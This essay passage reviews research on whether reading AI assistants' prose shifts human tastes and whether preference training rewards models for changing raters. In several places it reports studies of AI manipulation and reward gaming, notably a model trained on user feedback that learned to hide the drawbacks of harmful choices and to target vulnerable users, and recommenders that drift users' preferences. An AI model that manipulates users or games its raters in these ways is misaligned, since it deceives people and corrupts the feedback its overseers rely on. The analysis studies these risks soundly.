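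One detail of the study's design makes this weaker evidence for the loop. One group had seen five items five times each, and another had seen 25 items once each. Both had seen the same kind of thing 25 times, but the group that saw repeats liked new items of that kind more. Some of the effect must therefore have come from seeing the same item again, and an assistant's readers mostly see different texts. The group without repeats still rated the new items higher than students who had seen no flashes did, but the gain was smaller.

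An experiment on product design comes a little closer to style, since quite different products can share proportions, much as different answers can share a layout. Curmei and colleagues describe how researchers showed people pictures of invented products with various proportions. Each further exposure to a given shape raised its attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when something drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

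Two details in Cutting's data suggest the opposite. He asked 21 students how typical each picture was of Impressionism, and typical pictures were no more popular than untypical ones. If people had come to like the Impressionist style itself, one might expect them to prefer the most typical pictures. This is only weak evidence, because he had matched the pictures in each pair for style. Students also claimed to recognize Degas's dancers more than three times as often as the average picture, probably because they had seen other dancers by Degas and become familiar with the type. But across the whole set, people did not prefer the pictures they recognized.

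The ideographs and product shapes used in these experiments are very different from prose. A reader takes in a paragraph slowly, for its meaning, and usually wants something from it. Liking can clearly spread from one item to others of its kind, but these experiments give no estimate of how far a taste for short paragraphs would spread or how long it would last.

### Attraction, reinforcement and fatigue as rules

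The three taste rules of Curmei and colleagues apply after each item a person sees. In simplified notation, with x for the item's features and γ for the speed of change, the rule for mere exposure is

new taste = old taste + γ × (x − old taste)

If the taste rule of Wei and colleagues is applied to single items instead of a model's average output, each item moves a person's taste a fraction γ of the way toward that item, whether or not the person enjoyed it. Suppose a reader's taste for bullet points is 0.2, every answer is fully bulleted (x = 1), and γ is 0.1. One answer raises the taste to 0.28, and ten raise it to 0.72.

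Operant conditioning is learning from reward, and here the reader's reaction matters:

new taste = old taste + γ × |s| × (±x − old taste)

The surprise, s, measures how far the reader's rating of the item differs from what earlier ratings had led them to expect. Taste moves towards the item after a pleasant surprise (plus sign) and away from it after a disappointment (minus sign). A pleasant surprise of 0.3 raises the taste of 0.2 to 0.224, while a disappointment of the same size lowers it to 0.164. Disappointments change taste more, and the difference grows as the reader likes the item more. At a taste of 0.8, a disappointment lowers taste nine times as much as a pleasant surprise of the same size raises it.

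For hedonic adaptation, the return of feelings to their usual level, the rule ignores the item altogether:

new taste = old taste + γ × (baseline − old taste)

A reader whose baseline taste for bullets is 0.2 drifts back towards 0.2 regardless of what they read. If this pull is a tenth as strong as the mere-exposure effect and every answer is bulleted, the reader's taste settles at 0.93 instead of 1, so adaptation this weak would hardly slow the feedback loop.

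Mere exposure and adaptation combined also would not produce the inverted U, because taste approaches its final level steadily and never turns back while the exposure stays the same. Operant conditioning can produce a rise and then a fall. In simulations with a recommender that always chose the item it predicted the user would like best, the user's taste for an item grew until their expectations caught up. The item then no longer surprised them, a slightly poor experience disappointed them, and their interest fell almost to nothing before another item replaced it.

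Curmei and colleagues had no data from real users and offer the rules as hypotheses to test on a working recommender system. If mere exposure dominates, users' ratings should stay fairly steady even as the content changes, while under operant conditioning they should rise and fall in waves. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological research that shows such swings.

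## What has been measured in people who use AI assistants

Experiments with paintings and polygons can't show how people respond to years of reading an assistant's prose. The direct way to find out is to have the same people judge assistants' answers before and after a period of heavy use. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *PRISM-X*. In 2025, they retested people who had rated AI models in 2023, when few of them used AI every day.

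### The same raters two years later

The 2023 study, PRISM, had 1,500 participants. Each wrote a short statement of how an AI model should behave, then talked with several of 21 models and rated the models' answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". About 22 months later, 530 of the participants returned. Those who returned came from 52 countries, although four in ten were from Britain or the United States.

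By then, three-quarters of the group used AI more often than before, and 4% used it less. Daily users had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and people who had never used a language model had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. If exposure changes taste quickly, this group should have been a good place to see the change.

In 2025, Kirk and colleagues showed 530 participants their statements from 2023 and asked whether these still represented their preferences. 92% agreed or strongly agreed. Just under half edited their statement when given the chance, but the average edit changed only 121 characters, or roughly 20 words. The researchers sorted the preferences in both versions into 20 topics. Only one topic, guidance tailored to the participant, became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants in 2023 to 49.8% in 2025. Topics closer to taste in prose, such as formality and tone, did not change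 significantly.

The method favoured a finding of stability, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. People tend to agree with their own words, and anyone who left their statement unedited counted as unchanged. Asking participants to write a new statement without seeing the old one would have been a stricter test. Participants had also chosen to return, and someone who had come to dislike AI would have had little reason to sign up for another hour of using it.

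The one change that appeared, an increase of about 40 people, may be partly a product of the experiment. Before editing their statements, participants had talked with four models on four subjects and repeatedly judged how personalized each one felt, so personalization must have been on their minds. Personalization had also become a standard feature of AI services, and some participants may have learned to want it by using it. That would be a real effect of exposure, but there is no way to tell whether it happened without a comparison group that had avoided AI.

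More basically, the statements reveal little about taste. They express wishes, such as that a model be honest, unbiased or polite. A person could want honesty in both years and still have come to prefer bullet points in between.

### Old ratings and new choices

People's choices are better evidence than their stated preferences. Kirk and colleagues used the 2023 ratings to tune Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta had already preference-tuned. They trained one version on everyone's pooled ratings, and a second that also learned what was distinctive about each participant's ratings. In 2025, participants typed a prompt and picked their favourite of four unlabelled answers. Two came from these versions, one from the generic Llama, and one from a Llama model given a written description of the participant.

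| Model | Share of first choices | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on pooled and individual ratings | 31.8% | 355 characters (both tuned models) |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | 355 characters (both tuned models) |
| Generic | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | 262 characters |

The odds of choosing the pooled version were 1.31 times the odds of choosing the generic model. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a score difference of 0.27, which means people would choose the pooled version in 57% of head-to-head comparisons. Ratings from 2023 therefore still partly predicted what people liked two years later.

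Much of what they predicted was a preference for longer answers. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of choosing an answer by 1.57. At that rate, the 49-character gap between the tuned and generic answers would by itself multiply the odds by about 1.25, which accounts for most of the 1.31. When the researchers adjusted for length, the pooled version lost much of its advantage, but the version with individual ratings kept a significant advantage.

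The 2025 result doesn't show whether taste had changed since 2023, because nobody ran the same contest that year. In 2023 the pooled version might have beaten the generic model by odds of 1.15, or by 1.6. In either case taste would have moved a good deal by 2025, in one direction or the other, and the 2025 result would be the same. Comparing the ratings from the two years doesn't show whether taste changed either, because participants wrote new prompts in 2025 and judged answers from different models, so no one rated the same text in both years.

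It is also puzzling that the individual ratings added very little to the pooled ones. In the first choice, the difference between the two versions was of borderline statistical significance. If each person had a distinctive and lasting taste, their own old ratings might have helped more. Individual tastes may have changed, the 45 or so ratings from each person may have been too few to learn from, or people may like much the same things, which is closer to the explanation that Kirk and colleagues suggest.

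People's judgements are also noisy. After each set of conversations, participants both scored and ranked the four models, and they gave their highest score to their top-ranked model only 68.8% of the time. If someone's favourite can depend on whether they are asked to score or rank, even within a few minutes, a small change in taste over two years will be detectable only in the average of a large group.

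### What the tuned models did more of

Kirk and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5.4, score the answers for several traits from 1 to 10. The tuned models were more flattering than the other two (by 0.50 points), more inclined to act like a friend (by 0.63) and more specific (by 0.46). Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of each trait, and this held after the researchers adjusted for length. On a 100-point scale, each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for flattery and 1.1 for acting like a friend. The tuned models' added specificity therefore went with about twice the rating increase of their added flattery, so flattery was not the main reason people preferred them.

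This is good evidence that approval shapes a model's style, and that people still reward the resulting style two years later. Kirk and colleagues describe a cycle in which training amplifies the features that people reward, and less rewarded features become rarer in later training data. But this cycle doesn't require tastes to change, because people who liked a little flattery just as much in 2025 as in 2023 would produce the same numbers.

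When a model was more flattering in one turn, the participant tended to be more flattering in the next, and the model then tended to flatter more in return. The participants' increase was tiny, about 0.06 points for each extra point of flattery from the model, and nine in ten participants scored the minimum for flattery. This is a correlation between turns over a few minutes, and it concerns how people talk to a model rather than which answers they prefer.

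When GPT-4o played the participants, more flattery from the simulated user was followed by less flattery from the model, the opposite of what happened with real people. GPT-4o was also poor at predicting individual choices. Even after reading a participant's real conversations, it picked their favourite model only 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. This is probably a problem for anyone who wants to study the feedback loop cheaply by using language models in place of people.

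### Five days with a chatbot

A shorter study shows more clearly what changes with use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots. One had access to earlier conversations, one had a profile of the participant from a questionnaire, and the third started each day with no information about the participant.

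Participants came to view all three chatbots more favorably. Their ratings of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points a session from about 4, and their ratings of its competence and usefulness rose by 0.14 points a session. They also became more willing to follow its advice. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness did not rise significantly faster with a personalized chatbot. Because the forgetful chatbot could not build up knowledge of participants over time, Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to repeated exposure.

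Participants came to think better of the chatbot as an adviser, but their daily ratings of how appropriate its responses were changed by an average of only a thousandth of a point per session. Of the daily measures, this one is probably the closest to what a rater does in preference tuning.

It is harder to tell whether the rise in usefulness ratings reflects a change in taste. By the fifth day, participants may have learned what to ask and how to ask it, which would make the chatbot more useful to them even if their taste stayed the same. The topic also differed from day to day, and a later one may have suited the chatbot better. Everyone in the study used AI, so there was no comparison group to show how these ratings would have changed without the conversations. The results also exclude the roughly one in ten participants who did not complete all five days, and they may have been the ones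 who were tiring of the conversations.

One result hints that people can get used to a manner they dislike at first. On the first day, participants with either personalized chatbot were less willing to take advice than those with the plain one. The chatbot with memory had nothing stored yet and differed from the plain one only in its instructions to personalize, so its manner, rather than its knowledge, may have put people off. By the fifth day, roughly half of the gap had closed for the chatbot with the questionnaire profile, though the statistical evidence for this is weak (p = 0.046, in an unplanned analysis). The gap did not close significantly for the chatbot with memory.

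After five days, the experience had also made participants more accepting of people seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots. The largest shift, 0.74 points, was towards accepting that people share intimate information with them. Participants who used the plain chatbot or the one with memory became less comfortable asking other people for advice. If that lasts, AI-written text may make up more of what they read, which would increase their exposure to its style whether or not they prefer it.

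### Comfort among daily users

People who use AI writing tools every day find generated text more comfortable to read than less frequent users do. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) found this in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, an experiment with 297 people designed to study the speed at which AI text appears on the screen. Participants imagined that they were writing a story or a business document, watched an AI continuation appear, and rated it. Those who used AI tools daily or weekly also trusted the AI more than occasional users did.

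This is weak evidence that use creates comfort. People who find AI text unpleasant are unlikely to use it every day, so the whole link could come from comfort leading to use. Frequency of use also explained less than 1% of the variation in comfort. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as though ten different people had given them, which makes chance differences more likely to appear statistically significant. The comfort question referred to "the way the text appears", which participants could easily have taken to mean the animation.

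In the main experiment, participants thought the writing was better when it appeared at about 600 words a minute than when it appeared ten times faster, even though the researchers had assigned texts to speeds at random. If assistants get faster between two rounds of rating, approval could change for that reason alone, even if the answers and the raters' tastes stay the same.

### The penalty for an AI label

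So far, familiarity seems to make people friendlier to assistants, but people approve less of work when they believe AI made it. In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) showed Americans pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. They told some participants that AI had made the picture and others that it was by Mika J. Baker, an invented painter. About a third of the 470 participants were in a control group and saw no picture.

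On a seven-point scale, appreciation averaged 4.32 with the AI label and 4.93 with the human label. Under the usual statistical assumptions, someone who saw the human label would give a higher rating than someone who saw the AI label about 63% of the time. The AI label's penalty is almost as large as the average mere exposure effect in Bornstein's review.

The penalty did not differ significantly between people who had experience with generative AI and those who had none. One would expect some difference if familiarity reduced or increased the penalty. But the study can't show how repeated exposure affects it, because each participant saw only one picture and any experience with generative AI came before the study.

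Labels also affect how people judge prose. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells the same story about a bus ride in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each passage, then asked 556 people which version better matched the named style, such as science fiction or Cockney.

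| Labels | People chose the AI version | AI judges chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the labels moved people's choices by 0.25 to 0.30 points in either direction, slightly more than the 0.21 points by which people favoured GPT-4's versions without labels. Part of the effect may come from respect for a famous author, since the human label named Queneau. Haverals and Martin tested neutral labels only on AI models, which still preferred work labelled as human.

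The 13 AI judges were much more biased than the people. They were also more easily misled on an exercise that forbids the letter "e", which GPT-4's attempt used nine times. When this version was labeled as human-written, the AI judges chose it more often and the human participants chose it less often. Only about 30 people judged it under each label, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that labels influence people less when they can check the answer themselves.

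The label penalty probably matters less for preference tuning than its size suggests. Raters who compare two of an assistant's answers know that AI wrote both, so the penalty lowers both scores equally. A general prejudice against AI therefore does not train the assistant to avoid any particular style.

### When nobody knows who made it

A 2024 online test gives some idea of whether people dislike the look of AI work as well as the label. The writer of the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and asked readers which ones a human had made. The typical reader got 60% right. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) later analysed the answers of 9,152 readers who had also named and judged a favourite picture, in *Beauty Is Human*.

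Readers thought a human had made their favourite picture 76.6% of the time, while other readers thought this of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The gap was about the same whether the favourite was made by a human or an AI, so it does not come from people correctly recognizing good human paintings.

Two explanations fit these figures. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, which would mean the label penalty applies even when there is no label. Or they may like the picture first and conclude that a machine could not have made it. Readers named their favourite after making all their guesses, so the order of the questions doesn't show which explanation is right. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. For each extra point a reader gave a poem for quality, out of seven, the chance that they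 would guess a human author rose by 11.5 percentage points. However, readers may well have formed a suspicion about the author while reading, before they gave a rating.

If the second explanation is right, it limits how far a dislike of AI can correct the loop. A successful AI style would escape the penalty because people who enjoyed it would assume that a person had made it. The table shows that readers who disliked AI art were also prone to this assumption.

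| | Most negative about AI art | Most positive about AI art |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures judged correctly | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| Chose an AI-made favourite | 47% | 60% |
| Believed their AI-made favourite was human work | 80% | 56% |
| Other readers who thought those favourites were human work | 54% | 38% |

The most negative readers were only slightly better at spotting AI pictures, but they chose fewer of them as favourites, and the AI pictures they chose looked more human-made to everyone else too. Since nobody saw labels, their dislike seems to extend to features of the pictures themselves. A developer who tuned an image generator on these readers' choices would get pictures that looked less like typical AI art.

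A single test can't show whether exposure taught these readers this dislike. They may have seen so much AI art that they learned to recognize its common features and got sick of them, or they may never have liked that glossy look and formed a low opinion of AI art because of it. They also gave their opinion of AI art only after judging the pictures. Blog readers who volunteer for a quiz on AI art are an unusual group, and the organizer had removed AI pictures with obvious defects.

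There are similar hints that people have learned to dislike AI prose. Trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment rejected clichéd AI passages that weren't labelled as AI, and participants in Juzek and Ward's first experiment seemed wary of "delve". But either group might have felt the same before ChatGPT. To show that people learned to dislike a style, researchers would need evidence that they had liked it earlier.

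### Approval, comfort and trust

Two kinds of randomized experiment changed people's approval of the same work. The label experiments varied who people believed had made it, and the experiment on text speed varied how fast the writing appeared. None of these experiments varied how much AI work people had seen. Kirk and colleagues measured approval of answers in both years, but never of the same answers. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, closeness, perceived competence, usefulness and willingness to take advice changed with repeated use, while the rating of the responses stayed flat. Zhou and colleagues found differences in comfort and trust among daily users, but nothing shows that use caused them.

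Greater trust could still affect training. Users who feel close to an assistant may click thumbs-up more readily whatever the answer looks like, so approval would rise from one model generation to the next without favouring lists over paragraphs. Raters who trust an assistant may also check its answers less carefully. If they miss mistakes as a result, they will decide more comparisons by style, even if their tastes haven't changed.

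## Whether training rewards a model for changing tastes

If reading assistants' answers changes people's tastes, the change may be a side effect of giving people what they already like, or training may select for it. The difference matters because better training would strengthen a change it selects for, but not necessarily a side effect. In ordinary preference tuning, a change in later raters' tastes is almost certainly a side effect, because of how training assigns credit to answers.

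### Where the credit goes

In RLHF, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the reward model comes first and the assistant's training second. With the sleep advice from earlier, in bullets or in a plain sentence, the process might run like this:

1. The developer fits a reward model to this year's choices and freezes it.
2. The assistant writes both versions of the advice. The reward model gives the bulleted one 2 points and the plain one 1.
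3. The learning algorithm compares each score with the average, 1.5. It makes the bulleted answer more likely, in proportion to its lead of 0.5, and the plain answer less likely.
4. The developer releases the assistant. People read bullets for a year and come to like them more.
5. The developer collects new choices and fits a new reward model, which gives the bulleted version 3 points.

The extra point in step 5 comes too late to affect step 3. Suppose the assistant had also written a numbered version that scored 2 points, the same as the bulleted one, but would have made readers far fonder of lists. Training would have reinforced both versions equally, because reinforcement depends only on this year's scores.

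Next year's training rewards bullet points more, but only because people like them by then. A style that had changed people's tastes in its favor would score the same as one they had always liked just as much.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains a test for this kind of incentive. If a system could choose its influence on people's taste separately from everything else it does, and that choice would make no difference to its reward, then it has no incentive to control taste. An incentive requires a causal path from the system's decision, through taste, to its reward. In preference tuning, an answer may well affect taste, but the change in taste can't affect the reward because the reward model is frozen.

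Training can reward an answer for changing a rater's taste within minutes, but not for a taste that takes months to form. Raters choose after reading the answers, so their choice reflects any effect an answer had on them while they read. Carroll and colleagues point out that training can therefore reward flattery or a show of authority.

### Rewards that reach past one answer

Training could reward a model for changing a user's tastes if developers scored it on a long series of interactions with that user instead of on a single answer. Recommender systems already work partly this way. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest has deployed to keep people coming back. One favours recommendations that lead users to start using Pinterest for things beyond their established interests. That comes close to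 rewarding changed tastes, although someone who starts saving recipes may already have liked cooking.

Chatbot developers have started to measure success by what users do after a conversation ends. *SAGE* (2026) describes Ash, a mental health chatbot whose developer keeps testing new versions of its standing instructions. The main measure of success is whether users return the next day, though the developer rejects any version that does worse on safety or sycophancy checks. The developer chose this measure partly because it is easy to record, and partly because Ash's heavier users also show more improvement in depression scores. A version can therefore get credit for effects that outlast the conversation, though a day is a short time for anyone's taste to change.

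Training on live feedback can also reward a message for its effect on the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decided. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users tried the harmful thing.

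Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and each conversation had only two exchanges. They also found that a model can learn to target vulnerable users even when only 2% of users are vulnerable. That result comes from conversations with a single reply, in which the model exploited a weakness that users already had, so it is not evidence that training would reward changing users.

When users rate answers in live use, training rewards the answer they rated, even if answers from months earlier changed their tastes. If a reader has come to like bullets, their thumbs-up rewards today's bulleted answer. But when today's answers look much like last month's, rewarding either may have a similar effect on the model.

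### Short-sighted learners that changed their own data

Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners that should ignore the future would still change their own data to do better later. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
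| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did last round, defecting gives it half a point more reward in the current round than cooperating. A learner trained only on its present reward should therefore always defect, which gives it −0.5 per round, although always cooperating would give it 0. The basic learning algorithm defected, as intended.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many learners, each in its own copy of the game, and at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperators earn more, so the outer loop copies them, even though the training inside each copy of the game pushes towards defecting. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, and more frequent copying made this more likely.

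A second test gave the same result. Learners had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable in the next round. Basic learners guessed close to zero, while those under selection often guessed above 0.5, accepting a less accurate guess to make the next round easier. In both tests, the researchers kept the measure of success the same and changed only how they chose which learners to keep.

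Even without an outer loop, a short-sighted learner can wrongly learn to cooperate. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The learner tended to repeat its last action, so it usually cooperated after cooperating (earning 0) and defected after defecting (earning −0.5). Its estimates therefore made cooperation look better than it was.

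Thumbs-up clicks pooled over many months could mislead a developer. If months of bulleted answers made readers more generous towards every answer, bulleted answers would get most of their ratings from generous readers, which would inflate their scores relative to other answers. Comparisons between two answers avoid this problem because the same rater judges both.

Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the game so that the next learner in each copy benefits from any cooperation. This nearly eliminated the problem in both tests. The main exception was with small populations and very frequent copying, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

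It did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. Simulated users became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and visited more often if they liked that topic. Their interests would therefore drift even without selection, and the simulation tested whether selection increased the drift. In 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders selected for accuracy, selection improved accuracy sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, selection was associated with more drift only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Less accurate ones caused less drift with selection than without it.

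### Selection between assistants

Developers also run an outer loop when they decide which model to release. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, they trained reward models on fresh data, mainly annotators' choices, and scored only the next reply in a fixed conversation, so this inner training did not reward a reply for its later effects.

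In the release test, which covers a longer period, Meta typically gives a new version to a random 10% of users for a week and compares them with another 10% who keep the current one. Meta measures how regularly and how much people use the characters. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both measures, regularity by up to 8.8% and amount by up to 19.4%.

A version's result in this test would reflect any effect it had on its users within the week, including making them fonder of its manner, but not slower changes. If the current version has spent a year changing people's tastes, both groups already have those tastes when the test starts. A new version that writes like the current one may benefit, so the test favours continuity, but it doesn't favour versions that are good at changing people gradually. Nie and colleagues also track length, formatting and emojis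 to stop training from exploiting them, which should limit drift in the most obvious features of style.

Competition between companies could select for slower changes in taste. An assistant might make its users so fond of its style that rival assistants seem awkward, and other companies might then copy it. But this selects for changing tastes only if the benefit goes mostly to the assistant that caused the change. That seems doubtful while the leading assistants write so much alike, because a taste for bullet points acquired from one makes its rivals more appealing too. This similarity has much the same effect as context swapping. Selection may also be weak because there are only a few leading companies, each releasing a few model generations a year. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, selection had its strongest effect when populations were large and copying was frequent.

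### When the person being served can change

Suppose a developer did score long relationships. It would then have to decide whether to satisfy users as they are now or as they will become. Carroll and colleagues set out this problem in their 2024 framework. The standard model of sequential decisions has states of the world s, actions a, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects the person's judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each step then has two parts:

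- the action changes both the world and the person: (s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with probabilities that depend on a
- each possible version of the person has a score for that step: R_θ(s, a, s′)

A person's earlier self can judge what happens to their later self, and their later self can judge what happened to the earlier one. The sum of the rewards therefore has no clear meaning until someone decides which self's judgement counts at each step.

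In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. With the numbers from a mathematically identical example in the paper, his scores are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

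Suppose Bob rates each step by the preferences he has at the time. Leaving him alone for H steps earns a total reward of 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns more, 20 compared with 0. Over three, influencing him earns more, 100 compared with 30, even though he would have hated the idea at the start.

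The paper proves a more general version of this result for permanent changes. If the changed person would give higher rewards on average in the long run, the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon, however much reward is lost at first. A taste that is easier to satisfy could meet this condition.

Training a system to maximize reward over a shorter period does not fully solve the problem. Such a system chooses clickbait because it earns clicks immediately, while a system that also counts later reward may avoid it because readers eventually lose trust. Judging outcomes by a person's preferences at one time can also backfire. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate his life as a poet.

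Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a serious flaw in each.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The judgement of the person's current self at each step | Makes Bob a believer if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | The final self's judgement of everything | Makes Bob a believer even if there is only one step |
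| Initial reward | The first self's judgement of everything | Keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one; pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The judgement of the selves the person would have had without the system | Still pushes Derek into poetry; gives up on helping people improve their judgement |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how the person would have changed anyway | Often leaves nothing to do but nothing |
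| Myopic reward | The current self's judgement of the next step only | Chooses clickbait; limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | The judgement of one self that someone has chosen as correct | Depends on a contestable choice; can still push Derek into poetry |
| ParetoUD | An outcome that no possible self rates below inaction, and that no other such outcome improves on for one self without costing another | Often allows only inaction, as in Bob's case |

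The scores alone can't determine which objective is right. Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, yet any formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike.

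Carroll and colleagues place RLHF closest to final or myopic reward. Their definition of an incentive is broader than the causal-path test: an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy leaves people's judgements different from what they would have been had the model done nothing, even by accident. Ordinary preference tuning could therefore create an incentive to change tastes, in their sense, without rewarding the model for changing them.

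### Penalizing the change

One remedy is to penalize the system for moving people's preferences away from a chosen baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their two baselines were users' initial preferences and the "natural" preferences users would have developed from seeing random recommendations. The penalized recommender had to choose items that users would have valued under their initial, natural and current preferences.

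| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender pleased the users it had changed, but its choices would have had no value to those users as they were before. The penalty largely fixed this. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, though the paper calls the reduction slight. The researchers had designed the simulation so that some preferences were easier to satisfy than others, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift users towards the easier ones.

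To use such a penalty, a developer must predict how a new system will change people before releasing it. The penalty also discourages good changes, such as learning to enjoy something difficult. And the developer has to choose a baseline, much as they have to choose reference data. It is hard to say what the equivalent of random recommendations would be for an assistant's prose.

### Ignoring the path through taste

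Penalizing a system for changing people's preferences gives it a reason to hold them in place. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the reason to change preferences without adding a reason to preserve them. The developer marks part of the world, such as users' preferences, as "delicate". Training then scores each action as if that part had developed in some default way, regardless of the action's real effect on it.

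In the paper's example, a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the robot could push them into the river. A robot trained in the ordinary way pushes the person and earns 10. Under the new objective, training scores the short path as if the person were still there, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot uses the short path.

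For an assistant, this would mean scoring later answers by the taste a reader would have had without the assistant's influence. The assistant could still adapt to readers whose tastes changed for other reasons. But it would earn less reward, as in the ice cream example, and developers would have to decide in advance what counts as delicate. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the effect that the objective requires, so developers need a simulation or an approximation.

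One approximate remedy is to learn a model of people's preferences and freeze it. Ordinary preference tuning already nearly does this within each training run, so the remedy would change little unless developers moved to longer-term rewards or stronger selection.

Farquhar and colleagues reran Krueger and colleagues' news simulation with users' interests marked as delicate. Interests drifted more slowly, accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Interests still drifted because the simulated users became fonder of whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics.

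Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if accidental influence is mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. Taste in prose may not meet this condition. A style that is easy to read might win approval now and also become more appealing with exposure. Training would then favour the style for its immediate appeal, and people's tastes would shift towards it even though training never rewarded that shift.

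## Whether such drift counts as gaming the standard

A model games a standard when it scores well without doing what the standard was meant to measure. In the clearest cases, raters missed a fact, such as a mistake in the bulleted advice they preferred. Checking the advice would show that their approval was misplaced. When raters judge only style, there may be nothing to check. If a good style is simply one that raters approve of, a developer whose models win more approval each year seems to have succeeded, even if the extra approval comes from readers whom earlier models made fonder of that style.

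It is hard to say what has gone wrong here, if anything has. The readers really like the style, and there is nothing wrong with liking bullet points. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes the same difficulty for consent. When someone's preferences are genuine and unobjectionable, any fault must lie in how the person came to have them. But outside influence alone can't be the fault, since it helps form everyone's preferences.

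There are at least four ways to decide whether this drift counts as gaming the standard. The test might be whether raters approve now, or whether raters at some earlier date would have approved. The answer might instead depend on how the taste changed. Or some people may be better judges of style than others, in which case their judgment might be the test.

### Present approval as the standard

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume gives the argument for treating present approval as the standard, then disputes much of it. The argument holds that feelings, unlike opinions, can't be false because they aren't about anything beyond themselves, so "all sentiment is right". At most one of a thousand different opinions about the distance to Paris is correct, but a thousand different feelings about a poem can all be right. On this view, raters who like bulleted answers can't be wrong to like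 them, and giving them more doesn't cheat them.

The view also has practical appeal, since it would be odd to give next year's readers a style they dislike just because readers in 2022 would have preferred it.

But this view has some strange results. In the earlier example with two styles, raters could end up giving full marks to either one, depending on which they had seen more. If present approval is the whole standard, both outcomes are equally good, and a developer has no reason to improve the answers rather than wear down readers' objections to the existing ones.

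If every rater's feeling is right, there is also no basis for saying that a style has improved. Suppose 60% of users approved of one model generation and 75% approve of its successor. Today's raters might prefer the new model in a direct comparison, while the earlier raters might have preferred the old one, and neither preference would be more correct. So a developer who says that a model can't have gamed its raters, because approval is the only standard, can't also cite the rise in approval as proof that the style improved.

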